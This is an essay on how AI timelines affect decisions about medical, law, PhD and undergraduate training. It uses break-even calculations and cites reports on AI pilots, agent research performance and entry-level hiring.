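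If each check takes the same time at every stage, a doctor who checks one prescription in ten can oversee ten times as many as a doctor who checks them all. Prescriptions would then have to rise tenfold to keep the same number of reviewers busy. Demand may well grow, since the app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, while a dermatologist's visit costs $150 to $300. But tenfold growth seems unlikely for acne. The law would still require a licensed doctor, but there would be work for far fewer of them, and those who remained would compete to provide the signature.

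Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes the state's aim as expanding access without replacing human medical judgement. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes the chief strategy officer of Intermountain Health, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. If nobody replaced them, each remaining provider would have to treat two-thirds more patients to maintain the current total. A student who qualifies in 2034 could therefore enter a profession that is short of people, unless AI has raised productivity by about two-thirds. A shortage supports doctors' pay in the short term, but it also gives politicians a reason to relax the rules on medical AI, which makes later competition from AI more likely.

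The medical profession could also shrink without anyone losing a job, if hospitals stopped replacing doctors who retire. New entrants would then bear most of the loss, while established doctors might hardly notice.

None of this has happened on a large scale. The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April. The state refused but removed two drugs from the list. About 40 states have passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care. Some places are changing faster. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that an AI-based firm won in court a year after England's solicitors' regulator approved it. Medical students in most states seem likely to have a few years of protection after AGI, while fifteen years would be a much more hopeful guess.

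### Length, debt and the cheapest time to leave

Medicine and law give a student very different amounts of time to benefit from that protection.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full pay | Four years of school, then three to seven of residency | Three years of school, then the bar exam |
| Federal loan limit | $50,000 a year, $200,000 in total | The same |
| Pay during training | None in school, a modest salary in residency | Summer jobs in school, then a full salary |
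| Licence | After at least a year of residency | Soon after law school |
| Physical work | A great deal in surgery, little in radiology | Almost none, apart from appearing in court |

Until new loan limits took effect in July 2026, students could use federal Grad PLUS loans to cover the full cost of a degree. *Federal student loan rules changed dramatically in July*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes financial aid officers scrambling to find students other resources. A student who borrows up to the $200,000 limit at 8% interest owes $16,000 a year in interest. If she pays none of it during a three-year residency, her debt grows by $48,000.

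Leaving medicine or law costs least before the first tuition bill, and more with every term after that. A law student who leaves after her first year has lost a year's fees and pay, but she has usually had the chance to see what lawyers do in a summer job. A medical student learns later what the job is like. The worst time for her to leave is at graduation, when she has all the debt but no licence to practise, and she would be paid during the next stage of training.

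Jain left at this point. Suppose a graduate could earn $150,000 outside medicine and a three-year residency pays $70,000, so each year of residency costs her $80,000 in lost pay. Residency breaks even if she later earns about $190,000 as a doctor at a hazard of 10% a year, or about $230,000 at 20%. Many American doctors earn more than that, so pay alone would not justify leaving for most graduates, even those with short timelines. Jain's better argument is that the next few years will determine how medicine uses AI and that he wants to be free to take part. That may well be a good reason to leave if someone has a company to build.

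### Learning the job when AI does the junior work

A law graduate can have a licence and still know little about practising law. In *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, April 2026), Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins explain that lawyers acquire judgement by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations and having a senior partner harshly criticise their work. AI is taking over the document review, research and due diligence that juniors used to learn from. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that some of this entry-level work is already disappearing at large firms.

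Each firm saves money by automating junior work and would rather hire experienced lawyers trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, nobody trains them. Roberts and Wilkins add that as AI improves, its errors become subtler. Any careful reader can catch an invented citation, but only someone with experience will notice that a plausible clause is wrong for a particular deal. The profession could therefore need more experienced judgement while training fewer lawyers to exercise it.

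This makes law school a riskier investment for an individual student, but not necessarily a worse one. If she finds a firm that teaches her, the scarcity of trained lawyers will raise her pay, but otherwise she could end up with a licence, debts and no skill that clients would pay for. Her first job may matter more than her law school, and she can't know at 22 whether she will get a good job.

There are other ways to teach judgement. A contributor to The National Law Review suggests that firms spend the time AI saves on feedback and earlier contact with clients. AI could also generate practice documents with deliberate errors, or play opposing counsel. Roberts and Wilkins take these ideas seriously, and Wilkins often remarks that nobody has shown that tired associates reading documents at 3 a.m. learn efficiently. But they doubt that simulation can replace work in which a client's money or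 freedom is at stake, and point out that airlines make pilots serve as co-pilots first, however many simulator hours they have. A firm also has little reason to pay for better training if the lawyer may soon leave for a rival.

Law firms' current profits offer little reassurance to a beginner, because profits can rise while firms hire fewer juniors, and may even rise because of it. Roberts and Wilkins report in *AI & the Legal Profession* that profits at the 100 largest American firms are up about 54% since 2019. But 65% of corporate legal departments are moving work in-house, and the share that expect to spend more on outside lawyers has fallen from 58% to 37%. Wilkins thinks regulation and lawyers' role as gatekeepers are real defences against AI, whereas Roberts thinks AI will get around them, since every profession believed it had such defences.

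Medicine is less exposed to this problem, because nobody can become a fully licensed doctor without residency and hospitals depend on residents' labour. Residency posts will probably survive, but residents may learn less in them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses this risk, called "never-skilling", in AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*. He wants students to write their own notes and propose their own diagnoses before an AI tool shows them its version.

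The evidence for such a loss is limited but worrying. The AAMC describes a 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who used an AI tool to look for benign tumours during endoscopies. After three months with the tool, their detection rate without it had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. If experts can lose a skill that quickly, students who have always had the tool might never acquire it.

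Wachter would drop some memorization, such as the chemical steps of the Krebs cycle, conceding part of Tarifi's complaint. He would keep diagnostic reasoning "at least for now". At the AAMC's annual meeting on 7 November 2026, he, Marc Triola of New York University and Karan Singhal of OpenAI urged schools to quickly change what they teach and focus on doctors' human skills, according to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*.

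In Becker's Hospital Review's *'Clinical reasoning isn't going away'*, Charles Binkley of Hackensack Meridian Health says AI won't make clinical reasoning obsolete, while Miriam Hoffman, a vice dean at its medical school, says nobody knows whether doctors will need the same cognitive skills in 15 years. Hoffman's answer is less reassuring but more plausible. In 15 years, a student who starts medical school in 2027 will have been fully qualified for at most eight years.

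### What applicant numbers reveal

The number of medical school applicants rose 5.3% to 54,699 for the 2025–26 academic year, after falling for three years, according to AAMC figures reported by Medical Economics (2025). First-time applicants rose 8.4% to 41,830, according to AAMC's *2025 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2025), and total enrolment passed 100,000 for the first time.

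This is weak evidence of what students believe now. Most of these people applied in the middle of 2024 and had spent years preparing, so they made their choice before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The numbers also fluctuate for other reasons. First-time applications rose 21% in 2021–22, during the pandemic, and fell 17% the following year.

A rise in the number of students choosing these professions could even reflect pessimism about AI, because students who think it will destroy office jobs have more reason to choose a protected profession. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether students are ignoring AI or fear it.

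The Korea Times' *The MBA may have just peaked* (2026) reports that law school applications are up, while applications to full-time MBA programmes fell 27% for the class of 2028. If fear of AI were driving people away from graduate degrees, law school applications should have fallen too. The column attributes the MBA's decline mainly to visa restrictions, tighter student loans and a weak market for changing jobs, and finds no evidence that worry about AI contributed.

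Top students in South Korea may be starting to turn away from medicine. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fewer top-ranked students go all-in on medical schools* reports that 87.5% of students with the highest science grades applied to at least one medical school for 2027, down 2.3 percentage points. The share who applied to semiconductor programmes that lead straight to a job rose from 7.3% to 16.3%. These changes are consistent with a growing preference for short training and a guaranteed job. But medical schools also cut places in the general early-admission track, which could also explain the drop in medical applications, and the data cover only users of one consulting firm's website who chose to share their applications.

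### When the training still makes sense

Suppose a student starts in 2027, pays $50,000 a year in fees and could otherwise earn $60,000 a year. Residents earn $70,000, so during residency she earns $10,000 a year more than she would in the other job. The table uses the break-even formula to show how much more than $60,000 a year she must earn once qualified, assuming 3% interest, a constant hazard and 40 years of training and work combined.

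| Median date at which the premium ends | Medicine, with a three-year residency | Law | A two-year licensed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk from AI | $23,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 2040 | $57,000 | $33,000 | $21,000 |
| 2035 | $91,000 | $47,000 | $29,000 |
| 2030 | $430,000 | $131,000 | $75,000 |

If her median date for AGI is 2030, the bottom row applies only if a licence gives her no protection. If it protects her for five years, the 2035 row applies. Most American doctors earn over $200,000, a premium of at least $140,000, and the median lawyer earns about $150,000, a premium of about $90,000. On these assumptions, both degrees pay off if the licence protects her for five years, but not if it gives no protection. If she borrows the full cost at 8%, the premium she needs in the 2035 row rises to $166,000 for medicine and $71,000 for law, which would rule out some of the lower-paid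 medical specialties.

The constant-hazard assumption favours medicine because it includes a fair chance that doctors' pay lasts long after 2035. If the premium were certain to end in 2035, the student would collect a doctor's full pay for only one year and need a premium of $487,000. As a lawyer, she would collect five years' pay and need a premium of $74,000. Since her median date for AGI is 2030, medical school pays off mainly if AGI comes much later than she expects, or if the licence protects doctors for a decade or more.

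That bet can still be sensible for someone who thinks each outcome has a substantial chance, can keep her debt low and would choose a specialty with a short residency and plenty of hands-on work. It is easier to justify if she values caring for patients for its own sake. Jain himself advises people who find meaning in that work to do residency. A student whose median forecast is 2030, who mainly wants the salary and would have to borrow most of the cost, should probably give up her place.

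A student choosing law needs less confidence that transformative AI will arrive late than one choosing medicine, but more confidence that her first employer will train her. Law makes sense if she can attend law school cheaply, has good reason to expect a job that will really train her, and wants to do work that the law requires a human to do, such as speaking in court. She should be ready to leave after the first year if firms are cutting the jobs she hoped for. Paying full fees for three years to go into document review would be a poor choice on almost any timeline in the table.

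Nursing is a quicker route to a licence. An associate degree takes about two years in the United States, usually costs far less than $50,000 a year and leads to work that is partly physical. This kind of licence does not protect every task. Another of Utah's pilots, run by the company Expect Fitness, uses AI to draft exercise plans that physical therapists would otherwise write. But someone whose median forecast for AGI is 2030 could start training in 2027 and be earning as a nurse in 2029.

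## Whether to start or finish a PhD

A PhD can take almost as long as medical training, but the student usually risks much less money. *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, a report from the US government's statistical centre for science (NCSES), defines a research doctorate as one that prepares people to make original contributions to a field. Professional doctorates, such as those in medicine and law, prepare people to practise. Universities usually pay research students a stipend and waive their fees in exchange for research or teaching. A student may also publish her first paper within two years.

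Among people who earned a research doctorate in 2024, 73% had no graduate school debt, according to NCSES's *Education-related debt of research doctorate recipients, by broad field of doctorate*. The share was 86% in computing and 83% in engineering, but only 52% in education and 50% in psychology, where 9% owed more than $160,000. These figures leave out people who quit, but someone who leaves a funded programme after two years probably owes little, while a medical student who leaves then could owe $100,000 in federal loans alone. Fortune reports that Tarifi's warning about throwing away years of one's life also covers PhDs. Funded students, however, are paid during those years.

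### A PhD as a first research job

Some people who want to do useful research conclude that AI timelines should hardly affect whether they do a PhD. They point out that a PhD student already runs experiments and writes papers, much as she would in an entry-level research job, so a five-year PhD doesn't postpone her career by five years. If she skipped it, she would still spend her first year or two in a job learning the basics. Forecasts are also too unreliable for her to plan around a single date, and a good match between student, supervisor and project can matter more than when transformative AI arrives.

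Even if personal fit matters more than AI timelines, a shorter timeline means a PhD has to be a better fit to be worth doing.

The break-even formula can test the rest of the argument if it counts useful research instead of dollars and the interest rate is set to zero. Suppose someone in a research job produces one unit of useful work a year until AI takes over research. The table shows how much more productive a five-year PhD starting in 2027 must make her afterwards to be worth doing. The calculation assumes that she has 40 years of training and work ahead, and that the chance of AI taking over research in any year, if it hasn't already, is constant.

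| Her output during the PhD, compared with the job | Gain needed, median date 2030 | Gain needed, median date 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 218% | 36% |
| None for two taught years, then half | 168% | 26% |
| Half throughout | 109% | 18% |
| 90% throughout | 22% | 4% |

Counting the student's own research makes a PhD much easier to justify. But in every row, a student who expects transformative AI by 2030 needs a gain about six times as large as one who expects it by 2040 would need. Timelines stop mattering only if the student can do nearly as much during the PhD as in the job.

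That is most plausible in a programme without taught years. *Everything you wanted to know about doing a PhD* describes the typical British PhD as three years focused on research. Many American programmes begin with a year or two of classes, and the median graduate in 2024 had taken 5.7 years, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Those classes take up the early years, when human research is most likely to still be useful. Teaching also takes time from research, and it was the main source of financial support for about a fifth of 2024 graduates, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*.

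The comparison between a PhD and a job fails for students who have to pay their own way, since employees don't pay fees. It is also weaker in fields with long training. In biology and the physical sciences, more than half of the PhD graduates with a definite position go on to a postdoc, a temporary research post. A biologist who starts in 2027 and spends six years on a PhD and four as a postdoc could run her own laboratory from 2037. If the median date for AI taking over is 2030, she has about a 10% chance of getting there first, compared with 59% if the median is 2040. She would do research throughout those ten years, so she loses most if her main goal is to run a laboratory.

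Some jobs, above all professorships, require a finished PhD. Someone who wants such a job would have to choose a different career if she skipped the degree, so skipping it gives her no head start. But almost all of the degree's value to her comes when she finishes, so that value depends more on when AI arrives. In computing, this applies to a minority of PhD graduates. Of those who graduated in 2024 and took jobs other than postdocs, 28% went into academia, down from 53% in 2004.

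*Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, argues that people learn research faster at companies because they get feedback sooner, and that academics lack the computing power to study the largest models. AI employers care little about the degree, and the people leading interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. The essay also gives good reasons to do a PhD. Students are free to test their own ideas, which is how researchers learn to choose good ones, and many people who cannot get a job at a leading laboratory can get a PhD place.

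### Isola's replies to anxious students

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) answers ten worries he hears from his students at MIT. Some worry that next year's AI will do their work better, and he replies that reaching next year's AI may require the work they do now. He tells those who worry about money that a PhD in AI puts them in about as good a position as anyone to adapt. That may be true, but it is little help to PhD students in fields such as history. His last reply, that students can do a PhD "for the love of the game", doesn't depend on a forecast.

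His best reply is to students who wonder how they can start a five-year PhD when the world is about to change so much. He says a PhD student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so if the frontier moves, she can move with it. This is an advantage over medical school, where students can't rewrite the curriculum. How much it helps depends on the project. A machine learning student can often drop a question within weeks, whereas an ecologist halfway through a four-year field study would lose most of her data if she changed topic. Some supervisors also hire students for a specific project, which can make it harder to change direction.

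A PhD student can avoid working on an obsolete question by switching to another one, but only while people can still contribute at the frontier of research. If AI does better research on every question, switching won't help her.

Isola also answers a student who develops algorithms for cancer diagnosis and has heard that AI will cure cancer in N years. He replies that many lives are at stake in those N years, and that N might become 10N. His first point favours projects that help people soon, while his second favours long training, but only if the student thinks a long delay is reasonably likely.

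Suppose a student expects transformative AI in three years, and a five-year PhD pays $20,000 a year less than a job. If she were certain of that timeline, no salary premium could justify the PhD, because AI would arrive before she graduated. If there is a 20% chance that AI takes 30 years instead, she breaks even with a salary premium of $21,000 a year, at 3% interest. If the chance is only 5%, she needs $78,000 a year. AI could also arrive sooner than she expects. Ord stressed in an interview with Robert Wiblin that uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever timeline suits them.

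### How much of a researcher's work AI can do

The best evidence on whether people will still contribute at the frontier comes from AI companies' own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

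These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI explained in an earlier report, from September, that an AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at real tasks, and that tasks with an uncertain outcome were left out. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI warns that part of the increase since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

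Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 58% success rate for analysis and adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% reliability only on much shorter tasks, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

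None of these figures shows that AI could do a PhD, which takes thousands of hours and of which choosing the question is a large part. But a student who starts in 2027 will graduate in about 2032, and the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Infobae reports that the staff who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. This evidence is more relevant to a student of AI than to a student of ecology, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers.

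AI can weaken research training well before it replaces researchers. In Mint's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a computer security academic estimates that six weeks of work with AI tools produced what would have taken a PhD student at least a year. The academic learned as much as usual from the project, but no student was trained by doing it. Supervisors who need papers quickly may therefore have less reason to take on beginners.

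Students also delegate their own work to AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-generated writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026. Students who used AI this way were less likely to enter academic research than others in the same programme and year. Those already heading for industry may have cared less about learning to write papers, so this doesn't prove that AI harmed their training.

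Isola expects that becoming an expert will still take almost as many hours as before, and that people will want human experts even if AI becomes smarter than those experts. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) similarly argues that people who fall behind the research frontier cannot correct AI's mistakes, even if they are formally in charge. Isola and Chu are probably right that society will need such experts for some time, but it may need far fewer than universities now train, and a need for expert judgement doesn't guarantee jobs for new graduates.

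Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company hires more very experienced people than before because "returns on intuition" have risen. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that the junior share of its technical hires fell, although total technical hiring grew. If other employers do the same, a student may have no good job to give up for a PhD. It is less clear whether employers will count five years of doctoral research as experience.

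### A funded PhD compared with a job now

Suppose a student can start a funded PhD in 2027 with a stipend of $40,000, or take a research job at $60,000 or an industry job at $120,000. The table shows the premium over each job's salary that she must earn every year after the PhD to break even, on the same assumptions about interest, hazard and career length as for medicine and law. The premium is assumed to end when AGI arrives, because most researchers have no licence to protect them.

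| Alternative | Length of PhD | Premium needed, median date 2030 | Premium needed, median date 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research job | Four years | $37,000 | $8,300 |
| Research job | Six years | $76,000 | $14,000 |
| Industry job | Four years | $147,000 | $33,000 |
| Industry job | Six years | $303,000 | $55,000 |

If the median date for transformative AI is 2040, the PhD is a reasonable alternative to the research job, since she would need to earn only $68,000 to $74,000 afterwards. To do as well as in the industry job, she would need to earn $153,000 to $175,000, which is realistic in some technical fields but unlikely in most others. The true figures are somewhat higher, because her pay in either job would have risen with experience during the years she spent studying.

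With a median AGI date of 2030, she would need at least $267,000 a year to justify turning down the industry job. Some AI companies pay that much, but they also hire people without PhDs. If researchers' pay lasted for five years after AGI, the premium she needs over the industry job would fall to between $48,000 and $83,000, so a slow response by employers could change whether she should take the job.

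Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and already has a good research or industry offer should probably take it. If her only alternative is a job that teaches her little, a funded PhD is a sensible choice, especially if she can start research in the first year. She has only about a 31% chance of completing five years before AGI (77% if her median date is 2040), so she should choose a project worth doing even if she never finishes the degree.

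### Finishing is a separate decision

For a student partway through a PhD, only the remaining years count, as on any long course. Suppose she has one year left and could earn $80,000 more than her stipend by leaving now. If the median date for transformative AI is 2030, the degree must raise her later pay by about $24,000 a year for finishing to break even. If the median is 2040, it must add only $7,000 a year. With three years left, it must add $95,000 a year for the 2030 median and $24,000 for the 2040 median.

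The relevant premium is the difference between what a student would earn with the degree and what she would earn if she left with the same research experience. For a would-be professor, it may be the whole value of the career. At an AI company that judges her only by her work, it may be close to zero, and even one more year in the PhD could then cost her money.

A student near the end of a PhD asked the mathematician David Bessis how to cope with claims that AGI was one to three years away. In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis advises finishing, partly because students at that stage tend to underestimate themselves. He treats a postdoc or an academic post as a separate choice that depends on the person's opportunities and priorities. The distinction is useful because a postdoc begins another period of modest pay, and the argument for finishing one last year doesn't apply to it.

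PhD graduates may be taking postdocs because they can't find anything better. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell in every broad field of science and engineering, and in most of those fields postdocs made up a larger share of the positions they found. In biology, the share with a definite position fell by five percentage points to 63%, while postdocs' share of those positions rose by seven points.

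*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is by a former student who decided before starting to reassess the choice later and to leave if it was no longer right. When the time came, the student was unhappy and unproductive, and left. Someone who expects transformative AI soon could plan a similar review for the end of the taught years, when most of the PhD still lies ahead. If she has a job offer by then but isn't sure about leaving, she can ask for a leave of absence, which would let her try the job without giving up her place.

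## Moving early or carrying on as normal

Undergraduates, like PhD students, can leave or finish their degrees, but they face that choice at an earlier stage and have less to fall back on. A student halfway through a first degree can look for work now or carry on as if AI weren't about to change anything.

### The case for moving now

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who was active in the university's AI safety club, argued in 2025 that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, reports that he expected AGI in about four years and full automation of the economy in five or six. Jurković had earlier expected AGI in 2027, and in February 2026 his median estimate was the end of 2029.

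Suppose a student has two years of college left at the start of 2027. She could earn $40,000 a year without the degree or $70,000 with it, and AI takes over both jobs at the end of 2030. Ignoring fees and interest, she earns $160,000 if she leaves and $140,000 if she finishes. If the jobs last one year longer, she earns $200,000 if she leaves and $210,000 if she finishes. With fees of $15,000 a year, the jobs would have to last two years longer before finishing left her with more money. Jurković's subtraction therefore works for her as a purely financial argument only if she is confident that paid work will end within four or five years.

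Early entrants may also gain experience and contacts that later ones can't get. 虎嗅网's Chinese article *模型一代* ("The Model Generation", 2026) draws on interviews with more than thirty students, teachers and AI workers. An intern at a large technology company could use about 80 graphics cards to train AI models, while one in a university laboratory had eight. Some interns earned 3,000 yuan a day, which the writer, a humanities student, would have considered a good monthly wage. One doctoral student in AI estimated that the dropout rate among people around them had risen from 30% to nearly 50%. These are anecdotes from the most sought-after field in the economy, and a history student who leaves university won't get comparable resources.

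People who want to influence how AI turns out have a further reason to hurry. If AI systems take over AI research in 2028, the decisions that matter most may be made before then, and a researcher who qualifies in 2032 would miss them. Few people are prepared for such an early date, so each person who is ready might make more difference.

Alice Blair acted on a bleaker version of this view. She enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Fear of extinction is a reason to do something about the risk, which Blair now does as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. She has no plans to return to MIT.

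Other students are leaving because they see an opportunity. According to Hindustan Times' *Forget Wall Street. Elite Students Are Spending Their Summers on Startup Dreams*, Leïa Ryan turned down a biotech job, dropped her plan for a PhD in genetics and took leave from Yale, which she expects to make permanent. Her company, which builds knowledge systems for biology laboratories, had raised $600,000. Alice Jacob of Harvard was filling in corporate job applications before her final year when her father asked why she wasn't working on her own business. She spent the summer of 2026 at a start-up programme in San Francisco, building a platform that connects students with brands. Both could think the next year or two would be an unusually good time to start a company without believing that AGI was close.

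### The case for carrying on

A beginner who rushes may have little to offer. A second-year student who leaves to work on AI safety competes with people who have already published research or run organisations. If she can't find a job, she has given up the degree without gaining any working years.

People who favour patience also argue that most plans lose little from a year's delay, but the loss depends on the timeline. With a constant hazard and a median date of 2040, a plan that starts in 2028 instead of 2027 loses about 5% of its expected value. With a median of 2030, it loses about 21%. 80,000 Hours considers a year's preparation worthwhile if it makes someone 30% more productive, and a gain of that size would just make up for even the larger loss.

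The third reason is that the choice matters most if careers turn out to be long. The student in the earlier example gains only $20,000 by leaving if AI takes over almost all work by 2030, but if she works until 2067, the degree brings her an extra $30,000 a year for nearly four decades. A bad start can also do more harm over a long career. It can therefore make sense for a student to prepare for a long career even if she thinks a short one is more likely.

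Gauri Kshettry, who founded an AI company during her first year at Princeton, is staying enrolled because she values the intellectual growth and wants a safety net. The venture capitalist Ann Miura-Ko gave similar advice to student founders at a dinner, because it is hard to know which idea will become a billion-dollar company. Her advice carries some weight because she makes her living by backing young companies.

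Some people would carry on because they think AGI is far away, though the better arguments for finishing a degree don't depend on that. In 2025 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years, citing hallucinations and errors in reasoning. His point about reasoning looks weaker now. Dagens PS's *Lista*, a Swedish article on threatened professions, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published full or partial AI solutions to more than 370 unsolved mathematical problems and has since withdrawn at least three of those solutions.

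### A sprint against a slow start

An expected-value calculation shows how strongly the possibility of longer timelines can favor preparation. Suppose a first-year student wants to reduce the risks from AI. She can sprint, by studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to safety research immediately, or she can stay at university and build deeper skills. If timelines are short, sprinting achieves 5 units of good and staying at university achieves nothing, because everything changes before she can use those skills. If timelines are of medium length, sprinting achieves only 2 units, because she uses up her savings before learning the foundations, while staying at university achieves 50.

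If the two timelines are equally likely, the expected values are:

- Sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Slow start: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

At an 80% chance of short timelines, the slow start still scores higher, at 10 to the sprint's 4.4. The sprint is better only when that chance is above 48/53, or about 91%, and few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

All four payoffs are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 50. Using 50 means assuming that the student has the aptitude to become very good, finds a position where she can use her skills, and would have achieved almost none of this by starting work early. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

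| Who is choosing | Sprint (short, medium) | Slow start (short, medium) | Chance of short timelines above which the sprint wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first-year student above | 5, 2 | 0, 50 | 91% |
| A beginner with almost nothing to offer yet | 1, 1 | 0, 50 | 98% |
| A student with a one in five chance of reaching 50, who otherwise achieves 2 | 5, 2 | 0, 11.6 | 66% |
| A student who learns nearly as much on the job | 5, 40 | 0, 50 | 67% |
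| An experienced engineer | 30, 20 | 0, 50 | 50% |

The engineer should sprint if short timelines are more likely than not, while the beginner should almost never do so. Other students fall somewhere between the two, and they can partly find out where. A student who has finished a research project, and heard from people in the field that it was useful, has learned more about her own payoffs than she could from any forecast of AGI.

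Aptitude is hard to judge at 19, but people who do outstanding work usually feel drawn to their field, which makes it easier to keep going for years. A student who hates programming therefore probably shouldn't enter a field that depends on it, however urgent the work is. An opposing view is that people can learn almost anything, so a student should learn skills she can use immediately if she expects transformative AI soon, and foundations if she expects it later.

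### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, divides the future in a similar way but adds a third possibility. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, he described three scenarios:

- The leading AI companies are right. They automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2030, or even 2028 or 2029.
- The companies are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
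- Current methods run out and more computing power becomes too expensive, which leads to a plateau of perhaps several decades.

Todd had heard from forecasters with good track records that AI had about a 10% chance of automating AI research in 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's newer forecast is a reason to give the first scenario more weight than it had in May.

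Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter most. If AI develops more slowly, they can make a new plan. Todd counters with the example of someone who has just started college and might not graduate before AGI arrives. He suggests that after ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so she could reasonably gamble on having those years. He concludes that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario, and that younger people should lean further towards the middle one.

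Qureshi, who interviewed him, contrasts a recent graduate with a senior government official, and the hazard rate can help quantify the difference. Suppose each compares one effort to influence AI policy in 2027 with a similar effort in 2037, which matters only if AI's course can still be changed then. Suppose also that the graduate's influence grows tenfold over that decade and the official's grows by 50%.

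If the median date at which AI's course is settled is 2035, there is a 42% chance that it will still be unsettled in 2037. At those odds, the graduate's later effort is worth 4.2 times as much as acting now, and the official's is worth 0.6 times as much. If the median is 2030, the chance falls to 10%, so the graduate would gain nothing by waiting and the official would lose 85% of the value of acting now.

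Todd says the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of each contribution. More precisely, it is the year when her ability stops growing by a larger percentage than the value of a contribution falls. That could be years away for a graduate who learns quickly, but it has probably passed for most senior officials.

The tenfold gain is optimistic, though, because Todd compares a graduate with someone who reached an influential position, and most people who join a government department never reach one. If one in five people increase their influence tenfold and the rest only double theirs, the average gain is 3.6 times. Waiting until 2037 is then worth 1.5 times as much as acting now with the 2035 median, and about a third as much with the 2030 median. A new graduate with a very short timeline and ordinary prospects therefore has less reason to be patient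 than Todd implies.

### Fewer first jobs for young workers

Whether to hurry also depends on whether employers are still hiring beginners. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of young workers that was first released in 2025 and has since been extended to June 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

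Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. A year earlier, the gap for young people was 15%, measured the same way. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* gives the earlier figure as 13%, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

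Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their own work. Base pay barely changed. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he worries about a labour market that keeps its total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp" for beginners.

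Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates than others do, so anything else that hurt graduate hiring would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. But they point out that AI may itself hurt graduate hiring, because it is good at the written-down knowledge that schools teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

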